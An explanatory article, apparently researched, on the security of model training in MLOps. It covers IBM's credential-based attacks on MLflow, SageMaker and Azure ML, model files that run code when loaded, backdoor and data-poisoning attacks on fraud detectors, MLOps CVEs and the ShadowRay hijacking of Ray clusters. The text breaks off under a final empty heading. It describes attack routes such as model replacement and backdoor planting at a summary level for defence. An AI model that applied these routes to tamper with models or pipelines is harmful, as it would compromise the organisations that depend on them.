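# Security of the model-training stage in machine learning operations

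## The training stage and the claim that it is the most critical

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the practices and tools organisations use to build, test, deploy and maintain machine learning models. It borrows from DevOps, the methods software companies use to automate the path from a code change to a running product, and adds methods for managing datasets, running training and monitoring how models perform in use. Training is the stage at which data, code and computing power become a model. A program runs many examples through the model, measures its errors and reduces them by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

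In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a colleague can read them. In machine learning, as Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI*, developers instead change the data, settings and code from which an algorithm derives the model's rules. Someone who tampers with those inputs therefore changes the model, and the change may be very hard to see in the finished weights. Hawkins called training the most critical phase of MLOps in *Becoming the trainer*, the write-up of work by IBM X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their own systems. Judging that claim requires knowing what the other phases are.

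### One model from design to retirement

An insurer's fraud detector is a useful example because it is small enough to follow from start to finish. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) built two such detectors from real vehicle-insurance claims for *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, a study from the German insurer Debeka and two universities in Koblenz. One was a neural network, and the other used gradient-boosted decision trees, a long series of small yes/no trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of those before it. The example is divided below into five phases: design, develop/build, test, deploy and manage. These phases come from Hawkins and Thompson's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, the summary of a white paper that the same IBM team released in January 2025.

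In this scheme, design is mostly data work. The insurer collects, cleans and organizes past claims. The Koblenz dataset had 923 fraudulent claims and 14,497 legitimate ones, with 32 columns covering the policyholder, the accident, the claim and the contract.

In the develop/build phase, the team chooses a software framework, trains the model and tunes it. Training may take only minutes for a model this small, and a team will usually repeat it many times with different settings before keeping one result.

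Testers then run the model on claims that were not in its training data. Accuracy alone would be a poor guide, because a detector that passed every claim as honest would be right about 94% of the time but catch no fraud. Testers also need to know what share of the frauds the model catches and how many honest customers it flags.

To deploy the detector, engineers package it and typically put it behind a web interface, so the claims system can send it a new claim and get back a score. In the manage phase, which lasts as long as the model is in use, staff monitor its accuracy and the machines it runs on. Once fraudsters change their habits or the business changes its rules, staff retire the model and return to the design phase with fresh data.

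That return to design matters for security because the fresh data includes whatever people have sent to the insurer in the meantime. Kühlem and colleagues regard retraining as one of the easier openings for an attacker, who can otherwise expect a company to guard its training data well. A fraudster who files claims that the insurer accepts as honest has in effect added examples to the next training set.

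### Inside the training environment

The training environment is the equipment used in the develop/build phase. *Becoming the Trainer* (Hawkins, 2025), the slides for a conference talk on the X-Force Red research, traces a model's route through that environment.

A data scientist starts in a notebook, usually Jupyter, where one can write code, run it piece by piece and see the results on the same page. The training code itself normally lives in a code repository, which keeps every version and lets several people work on it. The notebook launches the code on a computing cluster, often machines rented by the hour from a cloud provider. The weights from each run go into artifact storage, along with the files needed to load them and metadata such as the settings used. The team picks the best run and enters it in the model registry, the catalogue of versions from which the company releases models.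 For the fraud detector, the registry might list version 7 as the one in use and point to the storage folder that holds its file.

An intruder could find credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) in notebooks, sometimes in plain text, for outside services and for the tracking server that records experiments. The intruder would learn at least as much from the cluster's machines. Programs there often receive credentials through environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a running program. According to Hawkins, these credentials frequently give access to the tracking server or the company's data lake, the large store that holds its raw data. The same machines may hold a copy of the training code and some of the training data.

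The repository gives access to the cluster in another way, because many companies automatically fetch the latest code and run it there. Anyone who can change that code can then run a program on the cluster without a password for it. An intruder's route ends at the registry and storage. These hold few credentials, although a model package can have passwords embedded in it. An intruder can use the registry's entries to identify a model worth stealing, and the storage contains the model itself.

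Attackers therefore tend to find credentials at the start of their route and the valuable assets at its end, which is why security specialists worry so much about lateral movement, the use of access to one system to reach others. *Towards Secure MLOps*, a 2025 survey of attacks and defences, adds that notebooks and experiment trackers often run with broader permissions than the task requires. Hawkins recommends that companies protect data scientists' accounts as strictly as those of database administrators.

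### What an intruder can damage

Security practice classifies harm by three properties, which the U.S. Code (2020) defines. Confidentiality means preserving authorized restrictions on access to and disclosure of information, integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it.

Each has a counterpart in training. If someone copies the fraud detector's weights out of storage, the insurer has lost confidentiality, and a fraud ring can test claims against the copy until it finds a kind that passes. If someone relabels fraudulent claims as honest in the training data, the data has lost integrity, and the detector will learn to pass such claims. If someone deletes the checkpoints, the saved copies from which an interrupted run can resume, or fills the cluster with other work, the insurer loses availability, because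 the new detector arrives late or not at all.

Machine learning researchers use these terms slightly differently. Kühlem and colleagues also count a model as unavailable when it misjudges ordinary cases so often that normal work becomes impossible, even if every server is up. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "availability" in the same broad sense when it classifies attacks, and it puts attacks on confidentiality under "privacy". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, found the three properties too coarse and split confidentiality and integrity into four degrees each. Their most useful addition is "contribute", the power to add material to something without being able to read it. The fraudster who files claims has this power over the insurer's dataset, but the conventional scheme treats that person as having no access to the training environment.

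The ways of corrupting a model differ by what the attacker touches.

- Data poisoning places harmful examples in the training data, so that the model learns something its builders did not intend.
- Training-code tampering changes the program that does the training. NIST's examples of targets include the random number generator and third-party libraries, which are often open source.
- Model-file tampering alters or replaces the stored model after training. IBM's research calls this "model poisoning", and there the aim was often to make the file run the attacker's own program when a server loads it, which need not involve the model's predictions at all.

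A backdoor is a result that any of these can produce. It is hidden behaviour that the model shows only under a condition chosen by the attacker, the trigger. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, a study of backdoors in models that work on tables of data, list the same three routes to it and give the definition in symbols. Write $F_\theta$ for a model with weights $\theta$, trained on clean data, and $F_{\theta^*}$ for the corrupted one. Let $T(x)$ be an input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y_t$ the answer the attacker wants. The backdoor succeeds when

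$$F_{\theta^*}(x) \approx F_\theta(x) \ \text{ for clean } x, \qquad F_{\theta^*}(T(x)) = y_t \ \text{ for every } x.$$

The left-hand condition keeps the backdoor hidden, and the right-hand condition makes it useful to the attacker. For the fraud detector, $T(x)$ might be a claim with an unusual but permissible combination of vehicle type, deductible and accident date, and $y_t$ would be "honest".

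With data poisoning, the attacker gets there by leaving the training program alone. Suppose the training set has $n$ examples, of which $m$ are poisoned, each carrying the trigger and the label $y_t$. Training looks for the weights that make the total error smallest:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n-m} L(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{y}_j) \right].$$

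Here $L$ measures the error on one example, and the hats mark the poisoned examples. The algorithm treats both sums alike. Since few honest claims contain the trigger, the model can fit the poisoned examples without getting worse at the rest, and a small $m$ can be enough.

Backdoor attacks vary in how well they work on real tabular data. Kühlem and colleagues tested them on models trained on two insurance datasets, one for predicting health claims and one for detecting vehicle fraud. The attack worked well on the models from one dataset and poorly on those from the other. Tajalli and colleagues reached success rates of up to 100% across five datasets and four types of model, and their method also worked against a commercial Google service. However, they assumed that the attacker had full access to the training data. An outsider is unlikely to have that access, but someone with a data scientist's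 password probably would.

### Two IBM statements

Hawkins argues that training is important because an attacker who gains unauthorized access to any component of the training environment could affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the models under development. In the scenarios behind this argument, testers started with stolen credentials and went on to steal and alter models, which shows that such access is attainable.

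In the earlier IBM publication, Hawkins and Thompson called design, rather than training, the most critical phase of the lifecycle, arguing that the quality of a model depends completely on the quality of the data that goes into it. Hawkins is an author of both publications, and the two statements are only months apart.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a phase can be critical in one sense and not in another. The statement about design comes from a general description of the lifecycle and concerns the quality of the model, while the one about training concerns what happens when an intruder gets in. Still, the argument from quality largely carries over to security, because an attacker can corrupt a model through the data it depends on, and Hawkins and Thompson themselves place data poisoning in the design phase. But Hawkins and Thompson had already written that access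 to MLOps platforms, which cover every phase, could harm all three properties. The reason given for ranking training first therefore applies equally to the other phases, and neither publication compares them.

The Intel researchers give a better basis for comparison because they ask what each stage must be able to read and write to do its job. Data collection needs full access to the dataset, training needs to read the dataset and write the weights, and a deployed model needs only to read the weights. On this account, training is the one stage where a legitimate process must be able to change the weights, which supports Hawkins. Yet the same researchers call the dataset the most critical asset of any AI system, which supports the earlier paper. They also hold that harm weakens as it passes from one stage to the next, so someone with unlimited control of the training data can only "influence"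 the model, while someone who can write to the weights controls it outright. However, even a perfectly secure training environment does not filter out poisoned data.

Whether training is the most critical stage also depends partly on where one draws the boundaries between stages. Hawkins counts artifact storage and the registry as parts of the training environment, so altering a finished model counts as an attack on training, even though training is over by then. *Towards Secure MLOps* uses three groups of phases instead of five, and puts identity systems, stored secrets and repositories under "Design and Setup". Hawkins would therefore class a stolen password that leads to the cluster as a training problem, while the survey would class it as a setup problem. A ranking that changes with the labels is of little use, so the comparison has to rest on the attacks themselves.

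### Four questions to ask of every case

An attacker can copy a model with read access to its storage but needs write access to replace it. Planting a backdoor through data requires control over some training examples and, later, over an input that contains the trigger. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require both. These requirements are hardly an obstacle in insurance, because anyone with a policy can file a claim.

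How far the harm spreads depends on what the attacker compromises. An altered file in the registry reaches every system that loads that version. A poisoned dataset reaches every model trained on it, including models not yet planned. A credential on a cluster machine may give the attacker access to the company's other systems, beyond those used for machine learning.

According to NIST, poisoning that degrades a model's performance across the board usually shows up in standard performance measures, whereas poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Backdoors are hard to detect by design, because the left-hand condition above requires normal behaviour on clean inputs. Cleaning the data helps more when the poisoned share is large, so an attacker who adds little poisoned data is harder to find. Theft leaves the model unchanged, and only access logs can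 reveal it.

Damage from an attack on the training stage can be hard to repair. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. The fraud detector is cheap to retrain, but retraining it on the same records would rebuild the backdoor, so the insurer first has to find out which of its 15,420 claims are bad, or which version of the code was the last clean one. A provenance record, a verifiable account of the data, code and machines that produced a model, shortens that search considerably. With a large model, a single training run is so expensive that even a team that knows exactly what went wrong may hesitate to start again.

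## How IBM testers moved from stolen credentials to stolen and altered models

Hawkins presented the X-Force Red research at the Troopers security conference on 26 June 2025. It consists of seven attack scenarios, involving three platforms, that the team had carried out for clients. MLflow is an open-source program that records training experiments and includes a model registry. Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure ML are cloud services that provide most of a training environment ready-made, from notebooks to storage.

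In all seven, the testers held somebody's valid credential and used functions that the platform offers to any authorized user. They did not rely on a programming error in the platforms. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes the platforms in IBM's earlier study as vulnerable to attackers with valid credentials. This is accurate but easy to misread as a software flaw, and no software update would have kept the testers out. How far they got depended on which credentials they found and what those credentials allowed.

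### From a phishing attack to the model registry

The first two scenarios form one chain. The testers entered the corporate network through phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks an employee into giving an outsider a way in, but this did not give them access to anything used for machine learning. They then raised their privileges in Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts on many corporate networks, until they could access other people's computers. From a data scientist's workstation, they took that person's Azure ML credentials.

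After logging in to Azure ML as the data scientist, the testers found a Jupyter notebook set up to send training results to an MLflow tracking server. The notebook contained the server's username and password in plain text, and the testers used them to log in to MLflow. They then used MLflow's web API to list the models in the registry and download all the files for one of them. They automated both steps with MLOKit, a tool that IBM published in January 2025 and extended that June.

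The password in the notebook connected the two systems. If the company had discovered the break-in and closed the data scientist's Azure ML account, the MLflow password would presumably still have worked.

Hawkins lists several things a thief could do with the files besides studying them for ways to fool the model. For example, the thief could adapt the copy into a competing product, or add a backdoor and pass the altered model on to other users.

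### What the other routes required

The other five scenarios started from different credentials, and the permissions attached to them decided the outcome.

In one case, the testers found a personal access token on a shared drive. The token, a string that works in place of a password, gave them write access to a code repository in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code. They searched the repositories for MLflow project files, which describe how to start a training job, and changed one to also give them remote control of any machine that ran it. The training environment then fetched the new version and ran it on a SageMaker machine. The same would have happened if a data scientist had updated the code by hand. The testers never needed a SageMaker credential. This was training-code tampering, although the testers were trying to control the machine, not change the model.

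A second route used start-up scripts. SageMaker lets a company attach a script to a notebook machine, normally to install software before anyone uses it. The testers began with AWS keys, which are credentials for Amazon's cloud, that someone had left in a public GitHub account. They stopped a notebook machine, attached their own script and restarted the machine. SageMaker ran the script as root, the account with complete control of a machine, so the testers gained that control. The attack required keys with full administrative rights over SageMaker. IBM automated the technique, which Or Azarzar had described in 2021.

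Stealing a model from SageMaker required much less access. With keys from a public GitLab account, the testers needed only read access to SageMaker and to S3, Amazon's storage service. Granting read-only access freely is therefore risky, even though its holder cannot break anything.

To replace a model, the testers also needed permission to write to S3. Read-only access to SageMaker was still enough, because a registry entry only points to a location in storage. The testers put an altered file in that location and left the entry unchanged. If an insurer's registry listed version 7 of its fraud detector, it would still list version 7 after such an attack, but every system that requested version 7 would load the altered file.

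The Azure ML scenario started with device code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a genuine sign-in page and so approves a login that the attacker began elsewhere. The testers phished a data scientist and used the resulting access token to download a model, alter it and upload it again. After the altered model was deployed, they had command-line access to the machine serving it.

### Why loading a model can run a program

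The altered files worked because some model formats can run code when a file is loaded. Saving a model turns objects in a computer's memory into a file, and loading it rebuilds those objects. Pickle, Python's built-in format for this, stores a list of instructions for the rebuilding, and some of those instructions can call functions that the file's author chooses. A program that loads the file carries out the instructions, so an attacker's code can run before the model scores any claims.

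*From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study by JFrog, a company that sells tools for managing software components, reports that most model formats then in use, not only pickle, could run code when loaded. Its researchers demonstrated this with a file in Keras H5, a format for neural networks, that opened the calculator program when loaded. JFrog calls such behaviour an inherent vulnerability. The format is working as designed, so there is nothing to patch, and users are safe only if they know about the danger. The researchers recommend Safetensors, a format that does not allow code to run on loading.

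An attack of this kind need not change what the model learned. In the notation used above for backdoors, the weights can stay the same, $\theta^* = \theta$, so that

$$F_{\theta^*}(x) = F_\theta(x) \ \text{ for every input } x,$$

with or without a trigger. Someone who checked the fraud detector on test claims would get the usual scores. The attacker has gained the machine that loaded the file, and with it the claims that customers send in and whatever credentials the machine holds. Hawkins's demonstration was cruder, because the testers replaced the model file outright, which would probably have left the service unable to score anything. Hawkins notes that the code can instead go into a file that keeps the original model, and only then do the predictions stay the same.

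How much an attacker gains also depends on how well the platform separates models from one another. JFrog's researchers uploaded malicious models to two model-serving platforms. KServe ran each model in its own container, an isolated environment for running a program, so the malicious model could not reach the others without another flaw that let it escape the container. Seldon Core ran all its models in the same container, so a single malicious file could copy the other models or change their answers.

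JFrog also describes how a malicious file could spread. A data scientist downloads a model from a public site, and code inside it runs on their workstation. The workstation often holds credentials for the company's registry, so the code can add itself to every model there and reach everyone who loads the latest version of any of them. This chain is hypothetical, but parts of it have happened. Hawkins and Thompson cite an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, contained code that would give an outsider remote control.

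### Flaws that let attackers in without a credential

All seven of Hawkins's scenarios start with a valid credential, but protecting credentials is not enough, because some platforms don't require them. JFrog's researchers examined six popular open-source platforms and reported more than 20 flaws in MLOps software. They found that three products, Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, would by default run code for anyone who could reach them over the network. Running a training pipeline means running code, so anyone who can submit a pipeline without logging in can run programs on the platform. Attackers took over training clusters through a similar gap in Ray, a program that spreads work across many machines.

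MLflow had 38 flaws rated critical or high in the two years before JFrog's study, far more than Jenkins, an older program that automates ordinary software builds. The count partly depends on how many people are looking for flaws. JFrog's explanation is that the platforms are young and that AI experts are usually not security experts.

In August 2026 attackers used an MLflow flaw to steal cloud credentials, as Arghire reported in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. The default MLflow server let anyone, without logging in, make the registry send automatic messages to other web addresses. Attackers could send those messages to addresses inside the victim's cloud, including the service that gives cloud machines their credentials, and read the replies. The security firm WatchTowr saw attacks within hours of the flaw receiving its public catalogue number. The US cybersecurity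 agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited on 19 August, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026).

This case is important for Hawkins's argument because the IBM testers needed a credential to get into MLflow, whereas these attackers got into MLflow first and obtained credentials they could then use on the company's cloud account. Version 3.15.0 fixed the flaw, but more flaws have followed. One that lets an attacker run code on versions before 3.17.0 became public on 27 October 2026, according to the vulnerability listing *MLflow < 3.17.0*.

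Amazon's software kit for SageMaker computes an integrity code from the model file and a secret key so that a server can detect a changed file before loading it. In May 2026 AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) disclosed that the kit had stored the key where anyone allowed to view the model's configuration could read it. Someone who could also write to the model's storage folder could therefore replace the file and produce a valid code for the replacement. Another component loaded model files without checking them. Besides updating the kit, users had to rebuild models made with the old version, because those models could still have the key in their configuration.

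AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) described a similar mistake that September in the part of the kit that runs training pipelines. In the newer version of the kit, Amazon's fix lets the user keep the key that makes seals and gives the pipeline a different key that can only check them. These bulletins independently support the IBM findings. They also show that an attacker can need less access than the storage permission Hawkins names, since write access to one model's folder was enough.

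### Which link each defence breaks

Hawkins recommends measures for users, notebooks, computing machines, storage and registries. They are easiest to judge against the chains above.

Several of Hawkins's recommendations would make the first credential harder to get or less useful. Hawkins advises data scientists to use password managers, keep separate accounts for machine learning work, and set expiry dates on access tokens. With an expiry date, the Azure DevOps token on the shared drive might have stopped working before the testers found it. Hawkins also recommends multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. This would help against an intruder who has only a password, but much less against device code phishing, where the victim completes the genuine sign-in for the attacker.

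Removing readable passwords from notebooks would have broken the first attack chain between Azure ML and MLflow. Hawkins suggests that notebooks fetch passwords from a secrets manager, a program that stores credentials in encrypted form. This is safer, though an intruder who can run code in the notebook may be able to fetch the password too. Running notebooks without root privileges would limit what such an intruder can do, and a time limit on running code would cut off a long remote session. The advice for cloud machines is to shut them down automatically when idle and delete those no longer needed, which shortens how long a stolen credential is useful.

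Hawkins lists no defence specific to the repository apart from the expiry dates, although the testers reached SageMaker in one scenario by changing code there. The obvious addition is for a second person to approve each change before any automation runs it.

Restricting who can read model files in storage blocks theft, and restricting who can write them blocks replacement. Hawkins also recommends checking that files have not changed, which depends on keeping the key safe, as Amazon found. Accepting only formats that cannot run code, as JFrog advises, would interrupt the attack one step later, when a server loads the file. Write access would still need to be restricted, because an attacker who had it could swap in different weights, including weights with a backdoor.

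Hawkins also published detection rules, which search a platform's logs for the traces of each attack.

| Attack | Activity that the rule matches |
|---|---|
| Theft from SageMaker | One user at one address lists the models, looks up a model's details and storage settings, and downloads files, all within 24 hours |
| Replacement on SageMaker | The same sequence, plus an upload |
| Start-up script on SageMaker | One user creates a start-up configuration and stops, updates and restarts a notebook machine within 24 hours |
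| Replacement on Azure ML | One account reads model and storage records, then downloads and uploads files |
| Theft from MLflow | Requests to search the registered models or download their files, or requests that carry the name of IBM's tool |

The rules that detect theft can raise an alarm only after someone has the files, but the company can still revoke the credential and find out what it has lost. The rules that detect replacement are more valuable, because a company that reacts before the next deployment can restore the old file and prevent any harm.

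The detection rules may raise false alarms. A data scientist might well list some models and download one during ordinary work, which would match the SageMaker theft rule. Hawkins, an attack specialist who claims no expertise in detection engineering, shows that the rules for Azure ML and SageMaker caught the testers' own attacks but gives no false alarm rate. The MLflow searches also work only if the company turned on extra logging when it started the server.

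### How much weight the tests can bear

The scenarios are good evidence that these paths exist. Hawkins states the minimum permissions for each SageMaker attack that starts from AWS keys and has released the tool, so other people can repeat the work. The scenarios don't show how common the paths are, because Hawkins does not give the number of clients, how many attempts failed or how often a client's staff noticed. The seven are presumably the ones that worked. IBM also sells the kind of test that the study describes, which gives it a reason to choose striking examples, although that motive could hardly have made the attacks succeed.

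A diagram in Hawkins's slides shows the research beginning after the attacker has obtained credentials, with phishing and leaked keys as possible sources. The study therefore does not estimate how hard it is to obtain credentials.

Other security companies have published figures on exposed credentials, though they too sell protection against the problems they count. GitGuardian found about 28.65 million credentials and other secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. Two of the IBM scenarios started with this kind of leak. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) covers more than 1,200 organisations that use its product. Of those that had adopted AI, 29.5% kept at least one AI key in an unsecured place. However, many of those keys are for paid services such as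 OpenAI's and would not give access to a company's own model registry.

Orca's figures on permissions are more relevant. Among organisations using SageMaker, 75.8% had notebooks that ran with root access, down from 98% in Orca's 2024 report, and 6.3% had notebooks with administrative rights over the cloud account. An intruder in a notebook with those administrative rights would hardly need the rest of Hawkins's chain. The decimals deserve little trust, since Orca gives both 86% and 92.9% for the share of SageMaker users with predictably named storage folders. Tenable, another security company, found that 73% of SageMaker roles, the sets of permissions that the service can use, were inactive. Companies could delete most of those with little loss.

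None of these figures counts actual thefts or alterations of models. The closest parallel to the read-only scenario outside a client test comes from the cloud-security firm Wiz. It searched GitHub for secrets leaked by companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms. SecurityWeek reported that 65% of those with a GitHub presence had leaked some. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes one unnamed company where a single access token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models.

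## ShadowRay: training clusters taken over through Ray

In every IBM scenario, the testers first had to obtain someone's credential. The criminals who took over machine learning clusters through Ray, a program for spreading work across many machines, needed only a cluster's network address. Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running programs, investigated two such campaigns and named them ShadowRay. Because these were real intrusions, they also give some idea of what attackers want from a cluster.

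### How Ray works

Ray is open-source software whose development is led by Anyscale and which the PyTorch Foundation now hosts. Engineers use it to move work from a single machine to thousands of nodes, the machines in a cluster (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). Large models need this because they do not fit in one machine's memory. Ray also helps with small models. For example, the insurer described earlier could train its fraud detector with 200 different settings at once instead of one after another. Ray can also run finished models that answer customers' requests.

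A user submits a job, which consists of a program or command and the number of processors it needs. Ray's scheduler finds nodes with free processors and starts the work there. Users can submit jobs through a web interface that runs alongside the dashboard, the page where staff watch the cluster. Ray's *Security* page describes the software as a way to "run arbitrary code", and Ray will run a training script or anything else it receives.

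For years, Ray's job interface required no login. Ray's developers expected people to run it on a private network where everyone was trusted, so a login would add little. But Oligo Security found that Ray's own deployment guide for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs on groups of machines, encouraged users to open the dashboard to every network the machine was connected to. Many ready-made set-ups on GitHub also exposed it this way. If one of those networks was the internet, anyone could submit a job.

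### The first campaign, September 2023 to March 2024

The oldest trace Oligo found was a remote-control connection opened from a Ray cluster on 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, listed Ray's missing login as CVE-2023-48022. When Oligo published its findings in March 2024, it had identified hundreds of compromised clusters.

Most of the compromised clusters were already running cryptocurrency miners, programs that earn digital coins by doing calculations, or had a remote connection open to the attackers. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. The victims included universities, medical companies and video analytics firms.

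*ShadowRay* (2024) is an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. It covers the same period and names education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit. MITRE relied on Oligo's report, not a separate investigation.

### ShadowRay 2.0

The second campaign came to light in early November 2025 but may have been running since September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's report on the campaign (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), describes new attackers who got in the same way as before. Judging by the explanatory comments in their code, they probably wrote parts of it with a language model.

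The attackers spread inside each cluster using Ray's normal features. Ray lets a program list the running nodes and assign a task to a particular one, which is useful when, for example, that node already holds the data the task needs. The attackers' job listed the nodes and sent a task to each one. A single accepted job was enough to reach the whole cluster because the nodes were built to take work from the scheduler, whereas Hawkins's testers had to find a new credential to get from Azure ML to MLflow.

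The attackers also used the captured clusters to search the internet for other open Ray dashboards. Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a GitLab repository. GitLab removed it on 5 November after Oligo reported it, and by 10 November the attackers had a replacement on GitHub. GitHub closed that one on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours.

### What the victims lost

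The clearest loss was availability. Attackers looked for clusters with graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation in training, and used them to mine cryptocurrency. On one machine the miner occupied 23.9 GB of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed the processor as idle. A team that relied on the dashboard would have seen training slow down with no apparent cause.

Several gangs were competing for the same clusters, and their scripts also killed rival miners, along with other programs that used more than a quarter of a processor's capacity. A training job would easily exceed that threshold. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the gangs often killed legitimate work, but they give no count. A team that saves checkpoints loses only the work since the last one, provided the attackers leave the checkpoints alone.

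The attackers took some confidential data and could have taken more. In the first campaign, the job history showed that they had copied password hashes, scrambled forms of passwords that a thief can try to guess. Oligo also found database passwords and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe on the compromised machines. Many were in environment variables, where Hawkins says to expect them. In the second campaign, the attackers took a password that gave full control of a company's production database. Criminals also collect such credentials by hiding malicious code in software packages, but here the credentials were already on the compromised machines.

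Attackers could also reach models and training data. One server had access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets, apparently several years of a company's work. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the archive as exposed but do not report that anyone copied it. They also say it would unpack to petabytes, which is hard to believe because that would require compression of more than 4,000 to one, and model weights barely compress. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, a news report from August 2026, says the attackers had "mined" victims for whole repositories of code and models, a stronger claim than Oligo's evidence supports.

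Neither Oligo report describes an altered model, dataset or training program, but the attackers had the means to make such changes. They had root access on some machines, and some of the machines they entered held model weights. They could also have used the Hugging Face tokens to replace models that other people download. In 2024, Oligo warned that an attacker could infect a model during training.

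The investigators reported no tampering with models, but they could have missed it. They had job histories, running programs, exposed files and the attackers' own scripts. Most of that evidence would not show a small change to a model's weights, and Oligo does not report testing any victim's model for a backdoor. However, the scripts were for mining cryptocurrency, collecting credentials, attacking other websites and spreading, and attackers seeking cryptocurrency have little reason to spend effort on a backdoor. Tampering was therefore probably rare or absent, but the owner of a particular cluster could not rule it out without checking.

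It is also unclear how many of these clusters were training models. One of the models Oligo saw was answering a user's question, and neither report separates training clusters from those running finished models. ShadowRay is therefore evidence about the machines used for training, but only partly about training itself.

Stopping the miner was not enough to clean up a cluster, because the attackers had set up scheduled tasks that reinstalled their software and had added their own login keys to some machines. The owner would also have to cut off outside access, rebuild the machines and replace every credential that had been on them. They would then have to compare any models trained while the attackers had access with copies kept elsewhere, or retrain them.

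### What a hijacked cluster costs

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100, an Nvidia graphics processor common in training, at $3 to $4 an hour. If a cluster has $n$ of them at a price of $p$ each, and the miners take a share $s$, the owner loses computing worth

$$n \times p \times s \ \text{ dollars an hour.}$$

Losing every GPU in a cluster of 64 A100s costs $192 to $256 an hour. The mining software in the second campaign took about 60% of a cluster's processors, which would reduce the loss to between $115 and $154 an hour, or roughly $83,000 to $111,000 over 30 days.

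The delay gives another way to estimate the cost. A training run that needs all 64 processors for ten days would cost $46,080 to $61,440. With only 40% of the processors left, it would take 25 days, assuming that speed falls in proportion. If the owner keeps renting the cluster until the run finishes, the extra 15 days cost $69,120 to $92,160. The real delay could be longer, because machines that train one model together often have to wait for the slowest.

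Oligo's totals should be read with caution. It valued one captured cluster of more than a thousand nodes at over $3 million a year in one place and $4 million in another. For a thousand nodes, that is about 34 to 46 cents per node per hour, roughly a tenth of the price of one A100, so most of the cluster must have been ordinary processors. Oligo also estimated that the machines and computing power compromised in the first campaign were worth almost $1 billion. The most expensive machine it priced cost $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. Reaching $1 billion would take about 1,165 of those running for a year, and many of the captured machines were presumably cheaper. The estimate is closer to the value of the equipment than to what the owners lost.

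### How many clusters were open

Two days after Oligo's first report, the internet-scanning company Censys published a much smaller count of 315 affected machines worldwide in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024).

| Date | Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Oligo Security | Thousands | Compromised Ray servers |
| March 2024 | Oligo Security | Hundreds | Compromised clusters, each with many servers |
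| 28 March 2024 | Censys | 315 | Affected machines |
| November 2025 | Lumelsky and Elbaz | Over 200,000 or over 230,000 | Ray servers reachable from the internet |

Oligo and Censys may have counted different things. A cluster can have one machine facing the internet and hundreds behind it, so the 315 visible machines Censys found could belong to clusters with thousands of servers in total. Censys found a login page on 77% of the 315. Ray had no login of its own at the time, so some owners may have put one in front of it.

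The 2025 figures come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They include honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers, but Lumelsky and Elbaz do not estimate how many. They say that "a portion" of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, without giving a number. The growth since 2024 is also uncertain, because they compare 200,000 with "a few thousand" in the text but call the increase tenfold in a caption, which would mean about 20,000 in 2024.

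Oligo sells protection against this kind of attack, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. Others can check the evidence for the campaigns without relying on those numbers, because Oligo published the attackers' repositories, addresses and software. It is still unknown how many of the roughly 200,000 servers an intruder could have used.

### The dispute over the missing login

In 2023, three groups, including the security firm Bishop Fox (2023), reported a total of five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but did not fix the fifth, a missing login. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why.

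Ray is designed to run the code that people send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can run whatever they like. Anyscale did not regard that as a bug. Outsiders have to be stopped at the edge of the network. The company had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it too much and neglect network security.

This argument is sound for a cluster on a closed network but much weaker for the clusters people actually ran, because Ray's own deployment guide encouraged them to open the dashboard more widely. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface. Anyscale accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a later version.

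OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and marks it as disputed, which means that the people who run CVE take no side. Oligo found that many scanning tools skip disputed flaws and that Google's database did not list this one at first. A company could therefore scan its software, get a clean result and still have an open cluster. GitHub published an advisory in November 2023 but did not review it until 30 September 2025, as OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) records.

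The security bodies have not fully sided with Oligo. CVE still lists Ray's missing login as a disputed flaw, but it accepted Anyscale's view of Ray's design when it rejected a second entry. The security firm VulnCheck registered that entry in November 2025 because Ray's new login was off by default, then withdrew it within a week at the request of MITRE, which helps run CVE. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, the entry was withdrawn because it did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. It also overlapped with the older entry.

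### The optional login and an attack through the browser

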